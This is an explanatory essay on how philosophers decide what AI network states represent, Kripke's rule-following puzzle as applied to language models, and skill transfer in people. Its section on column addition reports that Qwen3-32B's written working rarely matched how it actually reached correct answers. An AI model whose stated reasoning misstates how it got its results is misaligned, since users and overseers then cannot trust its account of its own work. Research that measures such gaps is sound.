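A network that relies entirely on grass is like the kimu. By Neander's reasoning, its state C stands for grass, so C responds correctly to both a cow on sand and a sheep on grass. Even people who agree that history matters therefore need to know more than how a network was trained to determine what its states stand for.

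### Similar structure

Some theories explain representation by how a system's states relate to one another. A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. A similar match between a system's states and the world is called a structural correspondence. In rats, cells that respond to neighbouring locations tend to be active together, and this correspondence may help a rat plan a route.

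Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are very easy to find. Suppose a larger version of the animal network places cows close to bison and far from camels. This matches the animals' biological similarity, but it also matches their habitats, because cows and bison stand on grass and camels on sand.

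On the theory Williams examines, the system must exploit the correspondence between its states and what they represent. Its later processing must respond to the relations between those states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. Slight differences in colour between neurons would not count even if they happened to match something in the world, because nothing in the brain responds to those colours.

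This requirement excludes many accidental matches, but it needs a standard of success, which the structure alone doesn't provide. Williams gives the example of a language model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people have heard about it. "Warsaw" is still a success if the model's task is to predict the word people are most likely to write, but it is now a failure if the task is to answer correctly.

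For Williams, a model's task depends on how it was trained. A model trained only to predict text has learned to produce likely words, whether or not they are true. Further training on people's ratings can favour true answers because they are true. On this view, two models could give the same answer for nearly the same internal reasons, yet only one would be wrong because their training gave them different tasks.

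### Whether training is the right kind of history

Evolution produces many variants and keeps those that reproduce, while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network. Neander's definition of a function in physiology mentions ancestors and genotypes, so it can't apply directly to a network.

Most historical theories, however, are broader than that definition. Dretske allowed functions that come from conditioning, and Shea allows feedback learning in general. These versions require that a state's past contribution to success explain why the system still has it. This seems true of C, because training strengthened the connections behind C when that brought the network's answers closer to the labels. If learning can give an animal's states their functions, it is hard to see why gradient descent could not do the same for a network's states.

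It is less clear which function training gives. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank's program that learned to reproduce the credit scores human assessors gave past customers. If the program gives a customer a score of 550, the number might stand for how creditworthy she is or for the score an assessor would have given her. These differ whenever the assessors were biased.

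The same problem arises with the automatic X-ray labeller that recorded pneumonia because a report mentioned it, even though the report was negative. If such labels drove training, a historical theorist could conclude that the network represents reports that mention pneumonia, and that it is right when it repeats the labeller's mistake. Most people who use the network would find that conclusion useless.

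### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from Donald Davidson, who raised it in 1987 against his own view. He imagined that particles in a swamp form, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. *What really lives in the swamp* treats Swampman's thoughtful answers to questions as the core of the objection, because they look like a clear case of representation. But Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on the standard historical theories his brain states stand for nothing.

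A similar case for networks is a random number generator that happens to produce exactly the cow detector's parameters. The resulting network gives the same answer as the trained detector for every photograph, but on a historical theory its state C has no content, so it can't be mistaken about the cow on sand.

Among the theory's defenders, Neander argues that we are used to well-organised things having a history of selection, so we wrongly assume functions where there are none. Millikan compares the theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, and likewise a state with the wrong history would not be a representation, however similar it seemed. David Papineau replies that his theory is about what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary creature can't refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia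 of Philosophy notes the objection that content can't consist of history if Swampman could have thoughts without one.

Shea accepts that Swampman starts with no settled content. But Landau and Keren explain that, on Shea's view, Swampman can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. This makes the objection much less troubling for a creature that learns, but it does not help the accidental network if its parameters never change.

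The comparison with water shows that the intuition about Swampman could be wrong, but historical theories still raise a practical worry. Rosa Cao observes that they fit poorly with the practice of scientists, who freely attribute representations based on how a system works now. Researchers who study a commercial model often don't know what was in its training data. If a historical theory is right, they may be unable to tell what the model's states stand for, even if they can trace every calculation.

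### Content that depends on future corrections

Buckner instead proposes a forward-looking theory, on which a state stands for whatever property error-correcting learning would most likely bring it to track better in its environment, if learning changed the state at all. His three-year-old daughter saw a tiger and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that she meant only cats. On this theory, her word was about cats all along because she would learn the difference once she found out about her mistake.

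Buckner's theory explains how a learner can be wrong even during training. It also implies that frogs, unlike people, lack this kind of content, because frogs will snap at small pellets indefinitely. Their states may still have a simpler kind of content.

The corrections must come from the learner's own failed predictions. If a teacher supplies the right answers, the teacher has already settled what the representation stands for, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. C learned from labels, so it doesn't qualify, but a version that learned by predicting what happens next in a video would. When the video shows a sheep on grass, C activates and the network predicts a moo, but the sheep bleats. After enough errors like this, the network would probably give more weight to the animal's shape and less to the grass, so C would have stood for cows even before the corrections.

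What the representation stands for depends on where the network continues to learn. If cows were always on grass and no other animal ever was, the network would make no errors from which it could learn to distinguish cows from their surroundings. Buckner quotes William James, who similarly doubted that we would distinguish cold from wet if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

A frozen model is a difficult case for Buckner's theory. His definition depends on what would happen if the state were revised, so a frozen model might qualify because its developers could resume training. But then the developers would be doing the correcting, and Buckner denies this kind of content to animals that can't learn from their mistakes. A frozen language model can notice and correct its own error within a conversation, but the correction usually disappears when the conversation ends, and Buckner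 requires a lasting tendency to make the error less likely.

The definition also refers to properly functioning error correction. Buckner therefore needs an account of proper functioning, and the historical theories are the obvious candidates. If he needs them, his theory depends more on history than it first appears to.

### Content that depends on deployment

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes that content in AI systems comes from what people use them for. A system's "deployment function" is what people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component has a function if it helps the system do that. For example, a chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

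A component can have a function even if the engineers don't know what it does. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but the plates' function was still to resist cracks, because that is how they helped the concrete do its job.

This theory easily handles two of the earlier problems, because a frozen model can have a deployment function, and so can the accidental network once somebody uses it. It also suits people who study networks to find out whether those networks will fail at their current tasks.

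If a farmer uses the detector to count cows, C seems to stand for cows, which would make both of its answers mistakes. But C might instead help to count cows by detecting grass, as the plates help concrete to last by resisting cracks. In that case, C correctly indicates that there is no grass under the cow on sand, and the mistake belongs to the system as a whole.

Suppose a second farmer copies the same file and uses it to find pasture. For this farmer, C stands for grass and both answers are correct, even though the two copies are identical. Ordinary instruments work the same way. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, and which one it measures depends on how people use it.

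The main drawback is that this kind of content comes from people. Philosophers who began with Dretske's question wanted to know how thoughts can be about anything at all, and an answer that relies on users' intentions can't explain how the users' own thoughts are about anything. This may be acceptable for software, but it becomes a problem if AI systems have thoughts of their own, or if two people use one running model for different purposes and the same activation is both right and wrong.

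### What changes when the setting changes

Historical theories and deployment theories can agree as long as people use a system for the task it was trained on. If the first farmer takes the cow detector to a beach to count cows and it fails there, both kinds of theory count the failure as an error. Millikan's and Shea's theories do so because C stands for cows as a result of its training, and the deployment theory does so because the farmer's purpose is still to count cows.

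The deployment and historical theories differ when the network's use changes but the network does not. On the deployment theory, the answer to the sheep on grass is correct given the second farmer's purpose, but on a historical theory C is still wrong about cows and merely happens to be useful. Content can also change on a historical theory, through more training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which no longer have the function of flight that its ancestors' limbs had. Similarly, C could acquire a new function if developers fine-tuned the detector to find pasture.

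Whether a representation keeps its meaning in a new context therefore depends on the theory, even if every activation is the same. A historical theorist has to check whether anyone has retrained the model since it acquired the state. A deployment theorist also has to check what people now use the model for.

### What experiments could settle

An experiment can show what C responds to. Researchers could paste the same cow onto different backgrounds, or change C directly and see which answers change. If C responds to the grass rather than the animal, that would settle what C stands for on Neander's view, but Millikan could accept the result and still hold that C stands for cows.

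Experiments can also show which structural correspondence a model exploits. Williams suggests adjusting a language model's activations to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the pairs of names that people often write together. These sometimes differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. If matching the real relations improves the model's performance more, the model probably relies on them. Y. Chen, Gan and colleagues did part of this in a 2023 experiment that Williams describes. They found that pushing activations away from a city's true location made two small models worse at naming its country, but they did not test the match with patterns in text.

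Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that behaviour under changed conditions is itself relevant to what a state represents. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing that the system can exploit, and using this information plays a causal role in robust behaviour related to the thing. The behaviour needn't be successful, since someone who always holds a map upside down still has a map. By this standard, tests on new backgrounds could support the claim that C represents cows. A failed test would not refute the claim, because Yetman offers these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

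Buckner argues that experiments on learning can resolve disputes that other data can't. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see. Researchers accepted this finding but disagreed for two decades about whether the chimpanzees represent seeing or only the direction of another animal's gaze. Buckner and two colleagues then tested ravens that had learned to look through a peephole to find food they could steal. When the ravens later hid their own food near an open peephole and heard other ravens, they behaved as if they were being watched, although they couldn't see another bird's eyes. Buckner concludes that the ravens represent seeing, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

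The same kind of test could show how a cow detector, or a truth direction that flips during a conversation, would change with further learning. The result would be evidence about content only for people who already accept that future corrections matter. Two philosophers could agree about what the detector has done, does now and would do after more training, and still disagree about whether it was wrong about the sheep. To settle that, they would have to argue about what the idea of content is for. Someone explaining why a network developed a state has good reason to use the network's history, while someone deciding whether to rely on the network tomorrow has more reason to start from its intended use.

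## Whether finite training can fix a rule

The rule for addition gives an answer for every pair of whole numbers, but any person has added only finitely many pairs. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that this makes it hard to say what makes it true that someone is following the rule. He presented the argument as a problem that struck him while reading Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models and concludes that good scores, even on out-of-distribution tests, don't establish that a model has learned a rule.

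### 68 + 57

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have said 5, because you have always used "plus" for a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and doubts only that you meant addition by "plus" in the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that she isn't suggesting you have a bad memory or make arithmetic mistakes. She lets you use every fact about your past behaviour, thoughts and brain, and asks which of them made it true that you meant addition. If none did, the same argument applies to what you mean now.

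The sceptic can raise the same doubt if you say you learned a general procedure rather than a list of sums. Suppose that to add two numbers, you count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. You have counted only finitely many heaps, so she can say that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by joining two others if either had 57 or more marbles. If you explain "count" by a further rule, she can reinterpret that rule too.

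In the parentheses networks of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, two rules really did fit the same training data, and the researchers could tell them apart by testing the networks on new strings. But the sceptic can always choose a rule that differs from the expected one only on inputs that nobody has tried.

### Hume's problem and "grue"

This argument resembles two older puzzles about induction, and *The Kripkenstein Paradox* (Yablo, 2011) compares all three using green emeralds. David Hume asked why we should expect the pattern to continue, so that the next emerald is green too. Nelson Goodman asked which pattern we should expect to continue. He called an object "grue" if it is green and has been observed before now, or if it is blue and has not been. In an example from *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (University of Notre Dame), a thousand observed emeralds have all been green. They have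 also all been grue, so they seem to support the prediction that the next one will be blue.

We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions time, since "green" can be defined the same way. If "bleen" means blue if observed before now and green otherwise, then "green" means grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, identifies this symmetry as the new part of Goodman's riddle, since any evidence for one continuation seems to support the other equally. He argues that the symmetry defeats the riddle.

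Kripke's question is about what the word "green" means. Perhaps you have always meant grue by "green", so that you ought to call a newly discovered blue emerald "green". Looking at the next emerald will show its colour, but not whether "green" is the right word for it.

All three questions arise for a classifier that has learned to recognise digits by their colour. Hume's question is whether new images will resemble the training images. Goodman's is whether the resemblance will be in colour or in shape. Kripke's is whether any fact about the classifier makes its answer to a new image a mistake under its own rule rather than a correct application of a different rule.

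Boghossian (1989) argues in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that Kripke's problem is not about the limits of our knowledge. If someone has all the facts and still can't say what you meant, the natural conclusion is that there is no fact about what you meant. Some philosophers disagree, including Hannah Ginsborg, who defends reading it as a problem about knowledge. Neural networks come unusually close to the sceptic's ideal case, in which all the facts are available, because their developers can have a complete record of the training data and every parameter. Kripke's problem differs from underspecification, where one training procedure can return many different predictors, because it arises even for a single predictor that someone has examined completely.

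### What you would have answered

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it, because it would break if something did. Similarly, you may have been disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked you for 68 + 57. According to the dispositional reply, such facts make it true that you were adding. In the simplest version of this reply, a network has learned addition if it would output the sum for any pair of numbers, and tests on new sums sample these dispositions.

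Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can define a function that equals the sum for every pair you could add and 5 for every other pair. Your dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. A language model can likewise process only a limited length of text at once.

Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. In 1989 Boghossian thought such a reply might work, because we accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if gases were ideal. But he argued that some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't give an actual tortoise the ability to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and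 Intentionality* (2022) describes Boghossian's later view that the idealisation needed for very long sums is also illegitimate. Adding them might take a brain the size of the universe. You could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with such a brain, but that doesn't mean you have the ability to beat him now.

Whether finite training can fix a rule for a machine depends on how the machine works. A program that adds column by column in a loop could add longer numbers with more memory and no change to the program. A transformer with a separate code for each position has no codes for positions past its limit. Someone would have to choose new ones, and different choices could lead to different answers. It is therefore more plausible that the loop is disposed to add numbers of any length. Kripke would still have asked what makes this the machine's true program, since real machines break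 down and he thought that what counts as a breakdown depends on the designer's intentions.

The dispositional reply also has trouble with mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means some function other than addition and her answer is correct, although we want to say that she means addition and made a mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers that people give in normal conditions, such as when they are clear-headed and sober. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this works only if people answer correctly in normal conditions, which is hard to guarantee without assuming that they mean addition.

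Applying Warren's proposal to a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits requires deciding whether a 40-digit sum counts as normal conditions. If it does, a network that fails on such sums has learned something other than addition. If it doesn't, the failure is no evidence of which rule the network learned.

Boghossian doubts that anyone can describe, without mentioning meaning or belief, conditions in which a person would never misapply a word. Almost any background belief can cause a mistake. Someone who trusts whatever the Pope says might call a currawong a magpie because the Pope said it was one. Similarly, a prompt that announces "opposite day" can reverse many of a language model's answers.

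Kripke's main objection was that dispositions concern what you will answer, while a rule determines what you should answer. The objection matters less when a company deploys a calculator, because the users already want sums and can judge its answers by that standard. It matters more when asking whether the network itself has made a mistake.

### Natural and unnatural rules

David Lewis accepted the simple answer to the sceptic, that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, while someone who follows quus has to do something different at 57. In a 1983 paper, he proposed that some properties are more natural than others, and that our words refer to the most natural candidates that fit our use of them. He considered quus "worse by a disjunction", so on his view "plus" means addition.

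On this view, a network that has only received numbers below 57 and adds them correctly has learned addition. A network that did output 5 for every larger number would have learned quus instead.

Boghossian objects that there is no obvious sense of "natural" that applies both to physical properties, such as electric charge, and to mathematical functions. Another objection is that you know what you mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about your past is simplest. This second objection is weaker when the theory is applied to networks, because researchers have to infer a network's rule from evidence.

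A more serious difficulty in applying Lewis's theory to networks is that naturalness is a property of the functions, not of the learner. In the parentheses experiment, the rule a network favoured depended on how many layers it had. Under Lewis's theory, a network could therefore count as having learned the more natural rule even when its next answer will follow the less natural one. We would then have to call that answer a mistake or revise our view of what the network had learned.

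More data would help a learner reject particular versions of quus. Barman and colleagues consider a learner that has to judge whether every number in an endless list is positive. It can answer "yes" until it meets a negative number, then switch permanently to "no". Whatever the list contains, its answer will be right from some point on, although the learner may never be able to tell that it has reached that point. Barman and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which the sceptic doubts.

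### Agreement with other people

Kripke, replying on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no fact about a person on her own makes her an adder. He holds that the rest of us may call her one if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes look like failed attempts at our procedure. Forgetting to carry is a mistake of this kind, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 is not. By this standard, people evaluating a network would need to examine the kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many.

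*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sets a stricter condition, arguing that a machine whose outputs match addition is not following the rule unless it takes part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what it does. Barman and colleagues similarly argue that other people keep holding a speaker to a rule, while a test compares a model only with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. The contrast is less sharp outside tests, because developers correct a model during training and users correct it in conversation. This correction may or may not make the model a participant in what Wittgenstein called a language-game. Barman and colleagues also note that a shared practice determines which answer is correct, but doesn't explain what ability produces it.

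Some philosophers go further than Kripke and hold that using a word correctly just means using it as the community does. Boghossian objects that whole communities make mistakes. On a dark night, 17,000 people could take the same cow for a horse, and on this view "horse" would mean "horse or cow". He also argues that Kripke's weaker version doesn't need a community. We could just as well say that Jones means addition if he has given the sum in most cases so far, without mentioning anyone else. People who check a model's answers with a calculator already apply this standard.

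These replies classify faulty networks differently. Here are two invented ones.

| Reply | Network that never carries | Network that is right up to 20 digits and wrong after that |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions (simplest form) | Has learned addition without carrying, and makes no mistakes | Has learned a function that matches addition only up to 20 digits |
| Natural properties | Has probably learned addition without carrying, which is also fairly simple | Has learned addition and carries it out badly, if the theory tolerates that many errors |
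| Agreement with others | Has not learned addition, because it gets too many easy sums wrong | Counts as adding if its mistakes look like slips and long sums are rare |

Boghossian concludes that facts about meaning are real but that we can't explain them in terms of more basic facts. Kripke had called this kind of answer desperate. Even if it is true, it offers no way to test whether a network has learned a rule.

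### Applying a formula to a new problem

Barman and colleagues recommend testing for abstraction, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output. They think these two abilities let a learner go beyond its examples. They tested ten open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The abstraction test used 214 pairs of school word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a formula for her income, (a − b − c)d. It then had to apply its own formula to a second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them in tests, and sells the rest for $17 each. This gives (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. In a separate test, the model solved the laboratory problem directly.

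| Task | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the new problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Apply its own formula to the new problem | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Apply its own formula, with much larger numbers | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models solved the problems directly almost equally well, but were about 15 percentage points apart when they had to use their own formulas. A model that wrote a wrong formula was not given a correct one, so some of this gap may come from writing the formula and some from applying it.

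In the last row, the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula for 191 of the problems. It applied 181 of these correctly with the original numbers, but only 90 with the large ones. Barman and colleagues conclude that finding the right abstraction doesn't ensure that a model will apply it correctly.

A comparison in their appendix suggests that the difficulty was mostly arithmetic. With the large numbers, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 55 points, to 36.4%, when it solved the problems directly, and by 43 points when it used its own formulas. When it solved the problems directly but also received the variables and their values, it scored 45.3%, slightly more than with its own formulas. The researchers had also turned off the model's extended reasoning, limited the length of its answers and rejected rounded results.

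### Right sums from wrong working

For the recursion test, the prompt gave the models a rule for column addition and asked them to write out every step. The rule adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and repeats with the digits that are left. For 95 + 17, it works like this:

1. 5 + 7 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1. This leaves 9 and 1.
2. 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so write 1 in front of the 2 and carry 1. No digits are left.
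3. Write the last carry in front, which gives 112.

Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit sums to 39% on 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. Even on the five-digit sums, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers came with correct working.

In one example, the model added 55,900 and 40,560. At each step it removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 as the next digit of the answer. This working would have led to 100,000, yet the model gave the correct answer, 96,460. Over all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its working. It recorded the right carry 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written 0. The model must usually have reached its answers in some other way.

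The prompt with the rule still helped Qwen3-32B on long sums. At 35 digits, the model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked only for the answer, and 14% when asked for brief step-by-step work. Copying out the shrinking numbers, which it did almost perfectly, may have helped it keep track of the columns.

In geometry, correct answers were also poor evidence that a model had used the correct method. The models received a rule, such as one for deciding whether three points lie on one line, and had to answer yes or no. OLMo-2-32B was right 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but gave a sound derivation in only 17.6% of cases.

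### Slips and missing rules

A model that scores lower on longer sums may still have learned the rule for addition, since people also make more mistakes on longer sums. Kripke's sceptic would agree, because her argument doesn't depend on such mistakes. Barman and colleagues allow for this, but they expect the accuracy of a system that has learned a rule to fall gradually rather than suddenly.

Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell gradually as the sums got longer, roughly as it would if each digit had the same independent chance of error. On that assumption, 90% accuracy on five-digit sums implies about 48% on 35-digit sums (0.9⁷), and the model scored 39%. Starting from that 39%, the same calculation gives 26% at 50 digits, and the model scored 28%. The same assumption doesn't explain Llama-3.1-70B's collapse. Its 82% accuracy on five-digit sums implies about 25% at 35 digits, but it got none right.

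Slips can't explain the wrong working, however. A model that writes 0 at every step and then gives the right sum has skipped part of the rule and used some other method. It may still be able to add, since a person asked to fill in a tedious form might also do the sum separately and write down the result.

The clearest failures came from small models that Barman and colleagues fine-tuned on addition. After training on sums of up to 15 digits, Llama-3.2-1B got 94.4% of new sums of that size right, but only 0.1% of sums with 16 or 17 digits. Occasional errors on individual digits could not explain such a large drop. This is a problem of length generalisation, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate difficulty in reading longer numbers from difficulty in adding them.

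Changing how a model represents digit positions greatly improved its accuracy on longer sums. After training on sums with up to 20 digits, Qwen3-0.6B got no sums with 21 or 22 digits right. With added codes showing which digits belong in the same column, it got 73% of those sums right, and 34% of sums with 23 or 24 digits. The codes contain no instructions for carrying. Barman and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to extend the examples to longer sums came mostly from a built-in bias. But every learner needs some bias, including a child learning arithmetic, so this result doesn't show that people follow rules and networks don't.

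All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and none could use tools. A model that can run code can add two 35-digit numbers with a one-line program. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may extend the range of correct answers, but say this fits their argument because tools add something beyond finite examples of use.

### What the scores can show

The experiments neither strengthen nor weaken the sceptical argument. If a model correctly added every pair of numbers up to a million digits long, its record would still fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for longer numbers. A person's record is finite too, so if the argument shows that networks don't follow rules, it shows the same about people.

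Barman and colleagues recommend tests that have the same problem. They criticise earlier tests for showing only that a model has mastered one more finite set of cases, but the 214 word problems and 700 sums in the recommended tests are also finite sets. Asking the model for a formula doesn't avoid the problem, because the sceptic can ask what the model means by the minus signs in (a − b − c)d.

A proof that a program adds correctly covers every input, which no test score can do. The sceptic could still ask what the symbols in the proof mean, but that question applies to any proof, so it gives engineers no particular reason to distrust this program.

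Apart from the sceptical argument, the experiments show that the small fine-tuned models did not learn a method that works much beyond the lengths in their training data, whatever we call the rule they did learn. Qwen3-32B's unaided arithmetic became less reliable at a fairly predictable rate. Its written working was a poor guide to how it reached its answers, so users would have rejected many correct sums if they had checked only the working, and would have learned little about the method from the sums alone.

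## Whether skills and meanings belong to the practice in which they were learned

Kripke made agreement with other people the test of whether someone is adding. Some philosophers and education researchers make the stronger claim that a skill or a meaning has no identity apart from the activity in which someone learned it. On this view, a child who sells coconuts and also does sums at school has no single skill of multiplication that she uses in both places.

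It is easy to mistake evidence for weaker claims for evidence of this one, so I will call them by different names:

- **The weak thesis:** how well someone performs depends on the context.
- **The middle thesis:** the representation that someone uses for the same problem differs between contexts.
- **The strong thesis:** the two activities have no competence in common, so there is nothing to transfer.

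If a child multiplies well at the market and badly at school, that is evidence for the weak thesis. If she also uses different methods in the two places, that supports the middle thesis. The strong thesis needs more evidence, because two different methods can still share parts, such as the knowledge that 35 is less than 40.

### Builders and green leaves

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls out a word, the assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring in response. Wittgenstein called the use of words, together with the activity it belongs to, a language-game. In another game, the assistant reports how many slabs are in a pile. "Five slabs" can therefore be an order or a report, depending on the part the words play in the activity.

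The example supports the idea that meaning depends on use, but not the strong thesis. An assistant who has learned to fetch slabs can already tell them from beams, and he needs the same ability to count them. Wittgenstein himself thought that language-games resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family.

Charles Travis argues that speakers can use even an ordinary sentence to say different things on different occasions while its words keep their meaning, which is called occasion-sensitivity. In his best-known example, Pia paints the reddish leaves of her Japanese maple green. A photographer wants something green for a picture, and Pia truthfully says, "The leaves are green." If she then says the same thing to a botanist who wants green leaves to study their chemistry, it seems false.

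Some philosophers reply that "green" leaves a detail unstated, such as whether the colour has to be natural, and that the context supplies it. Travis doubts that any list of such details could cover every occasion. On both accounts, though, the word contributes something stable that speakers take from one conversation to the next, while the standard for a true answer varies.

### Skill as a response to familiar situations

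The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts mostly don't follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommended, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the look of the road. On this view, expertise is largely an ability to recognise many kinds of familiar situation and respond to each.

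To test this, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard once a second. He still did better than a slightly weaker master. A 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon also suggests that familiarity matters. A chess master remembered positions from real games much better than a beginner did, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

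This account predicts that experts will struggle in unfamiliar settings. But most chess games soon reach a position neither player has seen, so Kaplan's responses must have depended on something that old and new positions share. His success shows that good play needs little conscious calculation, but not that his skill was a set of unrelated responses.

### Evans's generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought that seems to conflict with the strong thesis. According to his generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for any property G that she understands, and that *b* is F, for any object *b* that she can think about. If she can think that the slab is heavy and the beam is long, she can also think that the slab is long. Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense.

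Evans's generality constraint resembles systematicity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn offered systematicity as a fact for psychologists to explain, while Evans was saying what it takes to have a concept. By his standard, an assistant who can only fetch slabs does not yet have the concept of a slab.

A defender of the strong thesis could accept this and say that most skilled activity doesn't involve concepts in Evans's sense. The constraint also concerns which thoughts someone can have, not which problems she can solve. A child who understands the question "What is four times thirty-five?" but gets it wrong still satisfies the constraint. Failures of transfer are therefore weak evidence against it, and it doesn't predict how much will transfer.

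### Early experiments on practice

Around 1900, many teachers believed that subjects such as Latin trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea with simple tasks. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster. Before and after this practice, the researchers tested them on marking other kinds of words. In the first paper of the series, which describes tests on six people, Woodworth and Thorndike (1901) concluded that practice on one task improved another only where the two had "identical elements". Practice on one task could also make people worse at a similar one.

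This result counts against general mental training, but also against the strong thesis, because it implies that practice transfers when tasks share elements. Its weakness is that "element" is vague, so after any successful transfer a researcher can find something the two tasks shared.

In a review of research on human generalisation, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) propose more specifically that transfer depends mainly on whether people can use the same representations in both tasks, such as knowledge of musical notes for the flute and the piano. Using the same mental process is not enough. For example, training on one test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind, greatly improves performance on that test but often not on very similar ones.

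Transfer between distant subjects is rare, but Gilbert and Kim (2026) examine a case of it in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*. In a randomised trial in 30 American schools, children received either one or three years of a reading programme based on science and social studies. The longer programme also raised mathematics scores, measured 14 months after it ended. Better reading explained about half of this gain. The mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, so reading was part of the task.

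### Street vendors in Brazil

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods in the city of Recife. An interviewer posed as a customer and asked about prices and change. Within a week, the same interviewer gave the children a formal test based on the problems they had met while selling, with pencil and paper available. The children correctly answered 98.2% of the 63 questions they were asked while selling. On the 99-question formal test, they got 73.7% of the word problems right but only 36.8% of the sums with no context.

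The children also used different methods in the market and on the formal test. When a customer asked a 12-year-old for four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, the child started from 105, the price of three, and added 30 and then 5 to get 140. On the formal test, the same child worked out 35 × 4 using the school method. The child multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, wrote 0 and carried the 2, but then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, which gave 200. Carraher and colleagues found that children often confused the routines for addition and multiplication in this way.

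The formal test always came second, but this should have helped the children, because they had already worked with the same numbers. Their schooling is a bigger problem for the comparison, because one child had left school after a single year, probably before any lessons on multiplication. Some of the gap may therefore come from methods a child had never learned properly, rather than from a failure to transfer a skill. Five children are also too few to give reliable percentages for street vendors in general.

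### Market children and school children in India

In 2025, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published a much larger study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. It covered 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school, and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling.

Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities from children working in markets, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram. In Delhi, at least 96% of the market children gave the right total and change by their second try, and none wrote anything down. On a standard school test, 15% of the market children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, compared with 56% of the schoolchildren.

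The researchers also asked the Delhi market children about imaginary sales that were less and less like their own.

| Imaginary sale | Correct by second try |
|---|---|
| Their own goods at the usual price | 96% |
| Their own goods at a new price | 88% |
| Two goods at different prices | 69% |
| Two goods priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight | 61% |

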